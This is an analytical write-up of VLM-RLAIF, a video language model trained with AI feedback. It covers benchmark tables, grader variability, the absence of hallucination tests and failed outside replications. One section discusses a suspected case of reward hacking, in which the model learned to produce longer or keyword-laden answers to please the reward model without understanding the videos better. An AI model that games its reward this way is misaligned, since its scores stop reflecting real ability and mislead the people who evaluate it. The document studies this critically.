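On DREAM-1K, a test of video descriptions, the model trained with CuRe reached 48.2% precision, up from 33.4% for the model it started from, while recall fell from 38.3% to 36.3%. Some of this change may come from an extra round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. CuRe also replaces self-judging with a separate 235-billion-parameter model that checks the claims, while the model in training has 30 billion parameters. The reference descriptions come from Gemini 3.0 Pro.

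## Checking the result: benchmarks, hallucination and re-tests

VLM-RLAIF beats VLM-SFT, the model it started from, by a wide margin on every test in the 2024 paper, but none of those tests measures hallucination. When an outside group gave both models multiple-choice questions about videos, VLM-RLAIF did no better than VLM-SFT.

### The published results

The Video-ChatGPT benchmark uses a GPT model to grade each answer against a reference. Ahn and colleagues report a correctness score of 2.79 out of 5 for VLM-SFT and 3.63 for VLM-RLAIF. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which needs far more computing power, scores 3.85. Across all five of the benchmark's scores, VLM-RLAIF averages 3.49 and GPT-4V averages 3.51, and the researchers describe the two models as on par.

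The paper also covers three other tasks. In question answering, a GPT model checks each answer against a short reference and marks it right or wrong. In retrieval, the model being tested describes a video, and CLIP measures how closely the description matches existing captions. The table shows how often the right match comes first. In action recognition, the score is how often the model's first choice of action is correct.

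| Test | VLM-SFT | Best rival in the paper | VLM-RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, MSVD | 67.2% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Question answering, MSRVTT | 52.4% | 59.2% | 63.0% |
| Question answering, ActivityNet | 44.1% | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| Retrieval, MSVD | 26.7% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Retrieval, MSRVTT | 13.1% | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| Action recognition, UCF101 | 53.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| Action recognition, HMDB51 | 38.6% | 38.9% | 44.8% |

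VLM-SFT trailed the best rival on all seven tests, so VLM-RLAIF owes its whole lead to the feedback stage. (The paper gives the HMDB51 gain as 8.11 points, but its own scores differ by 6.17.)

The retrieval gain is probably the best evidence here that the answers became more accurate. CLIP compares the descriptions with the captions, so a GPT grader's stylistic bias can't explain the gain, and a description full of invented details should match the right caption less well. More detailed descriptions could still have an advantage because they are more likely to mention what the caption mentions.

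### How much the scores move between runs

GPT-graded scores are less precise than they look. In the survey *VideoLLM Benchmarks and Evaluation*, Kumar (2025) warns that different grader models may score the same answer differently. The VLM-RLAIF paper doesn't name the GPT version that graded the answers.

Ahn and colleagues tested VLM-RLAIF again for their later ISR-DPO paper, using the same kind of short-answer grading. It scored 81.0% on MSVD and 69.2% on MSRVTT, 4.6 and 6.2 points higher than in the original paper. These shifts are at least half as large as the published gains over VLM-SFT. Other models' scores also differ between the two papers, but by very uneven amounts. On MSRVTT, Video-ChatGPT scored 49.3% in one and 58.9% in the other, while Video-LLaVA scored 59.2% and 59.0%. A different grader, different prompts or different sampling settings could explain the changes, and neither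 paper separates these causes.

This problem probably has little effect on the comparison between VLM-SFT and VLM-RLAIF, since the researchers presumably graded both models the same way. Comparisons with other groups' models are much less reliable. Kumar lists GPT-4V at 4.09 for correctness and 4.02 for consistency, while the VLM-RLAIF paper lists its consistency as 2.80. With Kumar's figures, GPT-4V averages 4.06 and leads VLM-RLAIF on all five scores. The survey also lists two models, PLLaVA and IG-VLM, whose question-answering accuracies are within about a point of VLM-RLAIF's on all three tests.

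ActivityNet has a further problem because every training stage used Video-ChatGPT's data, whose videos come from ActivityNet. The VLM-RLAIF paper nevertheless calls its ActivityNet result zero-shot, meaning the model wasn't trained for the test. The ISR-DPO paper classes the same test as in-domain for its own models. Familiar material may have helped make the ActivityNet gain the largest of the three (13.2 points), even if no test video was used in training. But it can't explain much of the overall result, because the gains on MSVD and MSRVTT, which don't share this source, were still about 10 points.

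### No test of hallucination

VLM-RLAIF is meant to make answers more grounded, but Ahn and colleagues ran no hallucination benchmark. Their direct evidence is correctness scores and a handful of examples. In one example, about what a hammer thrower is wearing, VLM-SFT describes a white and blue dress, while VLM-RLAIF describes a red and white shirt with blue shorts. In another, about what a man does after finishing his drink, VLM-SFT answers that he walks over to a woman in a blue jacket and starts talking to her, while VLM-RLAIF answers that he picks up the ax and goes on chopping wood.

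The paper presents VLM-RLAIF's answer as the grounded one in both cases. Both are the right kind of improvement, and the second concerns the order of events. But the researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often VLM-RLAIF corrects a mistake or introduces a new one.

Correctness scores don't reliably measure hallucination. The grader gives one score to a whole answer, so an answer with several true statements and one invention can still score well. LLaVA-RLHF is a reason for caution, since ordinary human feedback greatly raised its general score but left its hallucination score unchanged.

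Suitable benchmarks have existed since 2024. VideoHallucer has 1,800 questions about 948 videos and covers invented objects and incorrect attributes, actions and order of events. EventHallusion uses 400 videos and focuses on actions and events, so it would be a good test for errors like mistaking wrapping a box for stacking money. VLM-RLAIF seems to have no published score on either.

Results for other models suggest that a gain isn't guaranteed. *VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-Video-7B. Two of these, TPO and RRPO, train the model on preferences, as VLM-RLAIF does. The model scored 51.4% on VideoHallucer before this training and 51.3% after either method. On EventHallusion, TPO left the score almost unchanged (63.3%, from 63.6%) and RRPO raised it to 68.0%. The paper's own method, which changes how the model picks its words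 and needs no training, scored 58.7% on VideoHallucer and 72.6% on EventHallusion. TPO and RRPO differ from VLM-RLAIF in their data and algorithms, so these results are weak evidence of what VLM-RLAIF would score, but they make it hard to assume that preference training on video reduces hallucination by default.

Both benchmarks use set questions, but much of VLM-RLAIF's output is free description. Checking those descriptions would require people or an automatic hallucination detector, and detectors built for the purpose perform poorly. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) introduces VidHalLoc, a test of 2,000 items. Each item has a true answer and a copy with one detail changed, such as a door that is open instead of closed. A detector succeeds only if it accepts the true answer and rejects the altered one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the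 time, and the best of four purpose-built detectors scored 34.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 83.6%. A strong general-purpose model could therefore give a usable estimate of how often VLM-RLAIF hallucinates, preferably with people checking a sample.

### The same group's re-scoring

The ISR-DPO paper also reports results under a second protocol, which Zhang and colleagues devised for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. It uses questions that need fuller answers and gives the grader a detailed caption as evidence. Most models score lower under this protocol, and the gap between VLM-RLAIF and LLaVA-Hound-DPO is very different.

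| Test | VLM-RLAIF, short answers | LLaVA-Hound-DPO, short answers | VLM-RLAIF, fuller answers | LLaVA-Hound-DPO, fuller answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD | 81.0% | 80.7% | 51.2% | 73.6% |
| MSRVTT | 69.2% | 70.2% | 41.4% | 68.3% |
| TGIF | 62.3% | 61.4% | 46.5% | 74.0% |

VLM-RLAIF is level with LLaVA-Hound-DPO on short answers but 22 to 28 points behind on fuller ones. Some of this gap probably reflects more errors in VLM-RLAIF's longer answers. But the new protocol, though supposedly stricter, can't simply be harder, because LLaVA-Hound-DPO scores higher on TGIF under it than under the old one. The new protocol closely resembles the feedback that LLaVA-Hound-DPO trained on, which also came from a GPT model with detailed captions, so we would expect that model to do well under it.

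VLM-RLAIF still does better than models that had no such advantage, averaging 45.8% over all seven tests under the newer protocol, against 35.1% for Video-LLaVA and 43.8% for PLLaVA. Ahn and colleagues had little reason to understate their earlier model's performance, except to make their new one look better. They didn't include VLM-SFT, so we can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning helped with fuller answers.

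### Oracle-RLAIF

*Oracle-RLAIF* contains the only outside comparison of VLM-RLAIF with its starting model. Shi, Glatt and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, released the paper in October 2025 and later revised it.

Their method replaces the reward model with rankings from a stronger model. The policy writes five answers to a question, and GPT-4o ranks them after receiving the same frames. The policy's own probabilities give a second ranking. Each answer gets a penalty based on the distance between its positions in the two rankings, and mistakes near the top are penalised most. Training favours answers with a smaller penalty than the group's average. The exact penalty is unclear because the published formula gives 0.68 when the policy puts the best answer second, but the paper's worked example gives 0.21.

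Shi and colleagues first tried to train VLM-RLAIF themselves for comparison, starting from the published VLM-SFT checkpoint and using the released reward model. They ran PPO for four epochs instead of one and cut the batch size from 256 to 64, which would mean about 16 times as many updates on the same data. They also found a few key scripts missing from the public code. Their version scored 68.5% on MSVD, 54.2% on MSRVTT and 46.1% on ActivityNet. These scores are only 1 to 2 points above VLM-SFT, whereas the original paper reports gains of 9 to 13 points.

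This replication failed, but it isn't clear why. So many extra updates against a fixed reward model could easily have damaged the policy. The VLM-SFT scores in the comparison match those in the original paper to the last decimal, so Shi and colleagues probably copied them, and a gain of 1 or 2 points between separate grading runs means very little. They also don't report scores for the original finished VLM-RLAIF checkpoint on these three tests, which would have shown whether the grading or the training was responsible. Oracle-RLAIF scored 73.5%, 60.8% and 48.0%, higher than the retrained VLM-RLAIF but lower than the published one on all three tests.

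The other experiment avoids most of these problems because it uses the VLM-RLAIF team's own finished checkpoint. Shi and colleagues tested that checkpoint on the short and medium-length videos of Video-MME, a multiple-choice test that doesn't need a GPT grader or reuse videos from existing evaluation datasets.

| Question type | VLM-SFT | VLM-RLAIF | Oracle-RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 48.2% | 38.8% | 50.1% |
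| Action | 32.9% | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| Object | 39.5% | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| Spatial | 43.3% | 45.1% | 43.4% |
| Attribute | 39.5% | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Counting | 19.6% | 19.4% | 29.5% |
| Text on screen | 34.5% | 34.6% | 37.8% |
| Summary of information | 50.1% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| Overall | 37.5% | 36.9% | 43.2% |

The overall difference between VLM-SFT and VLM-RLAIF is negligible. According to Kumar, Video-MME has 2,700 questions in total, so 0.6 points is at most 16 questions. The 9.4-point fall on temporal questions is more worrying, especially because VLM-RLAIF had gained most in temporal understanding on the Video-ChatGPT benchmark. Shi and colleagues don't report how many temporal questions there were. If there were only 100 or so, a fall of this size could be due to chance.

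The contents of the released model are also not entirely certain. The project page by Ahn and colleagues gives Vicuna as an example of the language model. Shi and colleagues describe the language model as LLaMA-2 and add a Q-Former, which condenses image features into a fixed number of vectors. The design in the VLM-RLAIF paper has no Q-Former. Ahn and colleagues' lab uploaded the weights as SNUMPR's *vlm_rlaif_video_llava_7b*, and the file list identifies a LLaVA model built on the Llama family. The model card, SNUMPR's *VLM-RLAIF*, doesn't name a base model. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so both accounts of the language model may be right, but the Q-Former looks like a mistake. The uncertainty shouldn't affect the comparison much, provided that the two checkpoints share a base.

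### Why the gain might have disappeared

Shi and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the reward model gave higher scores to surface features such as length or certain keywords, so PPO trained the policy to produce those instead of understanding the videos better. This is plausible, given that the VLM-RLAIF paper mentions no penalty for length and that self-judging without context favoured longer answers in the ISR-DPO experiments. It would also explain why scores rose with a GPT grader but stayed flat on multiple-choice questions, where style doesn't affect the score.

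Shi and colleagues didn't test their hypothesis about length and keywords, for example by comparing answer lengths before and after PPO. When they ranked answers with the released reward model instead of GPT-4o, GPT-4o matched or beat it on every question-answering test. If the reward model matched GPT-4o on any test, it can't have been rewarding only length and keywords. They also suggest that VLM-SFT did better because it stayed close to human-curated data, but only about a fifth of its training examples came from human-labelled question-answering datasets, and ChatGPT wrote more than half.

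The multiple-choice format is another possible cause. PPO trained the policy on open questions, and a model can get better at those while getting worse at picking a letter. Both models score below 20% on counting in Video-MME, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. This suggests that they had trouble with the format as well as with the videos. However, Oracle-RLAIF started from the same model and also trained on open questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy went up. Training on open questions therefore doesn't always lower multiple-choice accuracy, though the kind of answer that the feedback rewards may matter.

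Video length probably matters too. Kumar gives average lengths of 10 seconds for MSVD and 15 seconds for MSRVTT. VLM-RLAIF takes 50 frames from any video, so it gets about five frames per second from a typical MSVD clip but only one every 12 seconds from a ten-minute video. Better use of the frames may not help when the relevant moment falls between them. This could explain why VLM-RLAIF does no better than VLM-SFT, but not why it does worse, because both models get the same frames.

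Shi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they stood to benefit from a weak result for VLM-RLAIF. They also don't describe how they turned the model's answers into multiple-choice selections. But they do report the missing scripts and the changed settings, and anyone can repeat the Video-MME test with the public checkpoints.

Their account of the ActivityNet result is less convincing. They attribute the original paper's much higher score to ActivityNet captions used to train the reward model, and say they left this data out. But they used the released reward model, which would already have been trained on those captions. Their version also falls short of the published scores by 11.2 points on ActivityNet, 7.9 on MSVD and 8.8 on MSRVTT. Overlap with ActivityNet might explain the extra 3 points or so there, but the rest must come from something that affects all three tests, such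 as the changed settings, the missing scripts or the grader.

### The limitations the authors named

Ahn and colleagues end their paper with two limitations. The method depends on the model's own output, so they say more research on synthetic data is needed. They also hadn't tested some tasks that matter in real use, such as temporal reasoning.

The Video-MME result bears directly on temporal reasoning and suggests that the omission was serious. The VLM-RLAIF paper leaves temporal reasoning to future work and doesn't suggest that the training might make a model worse at it. The concern about generated feedback is also justified, since reward hacking is one way poor feedback could cause harm. But the ISR-DPO and Oracle-RLAIF results indicate that the size of the gain, and perhaps its existence, depends on how the answers are graded, a problem the paper doesn't mention.
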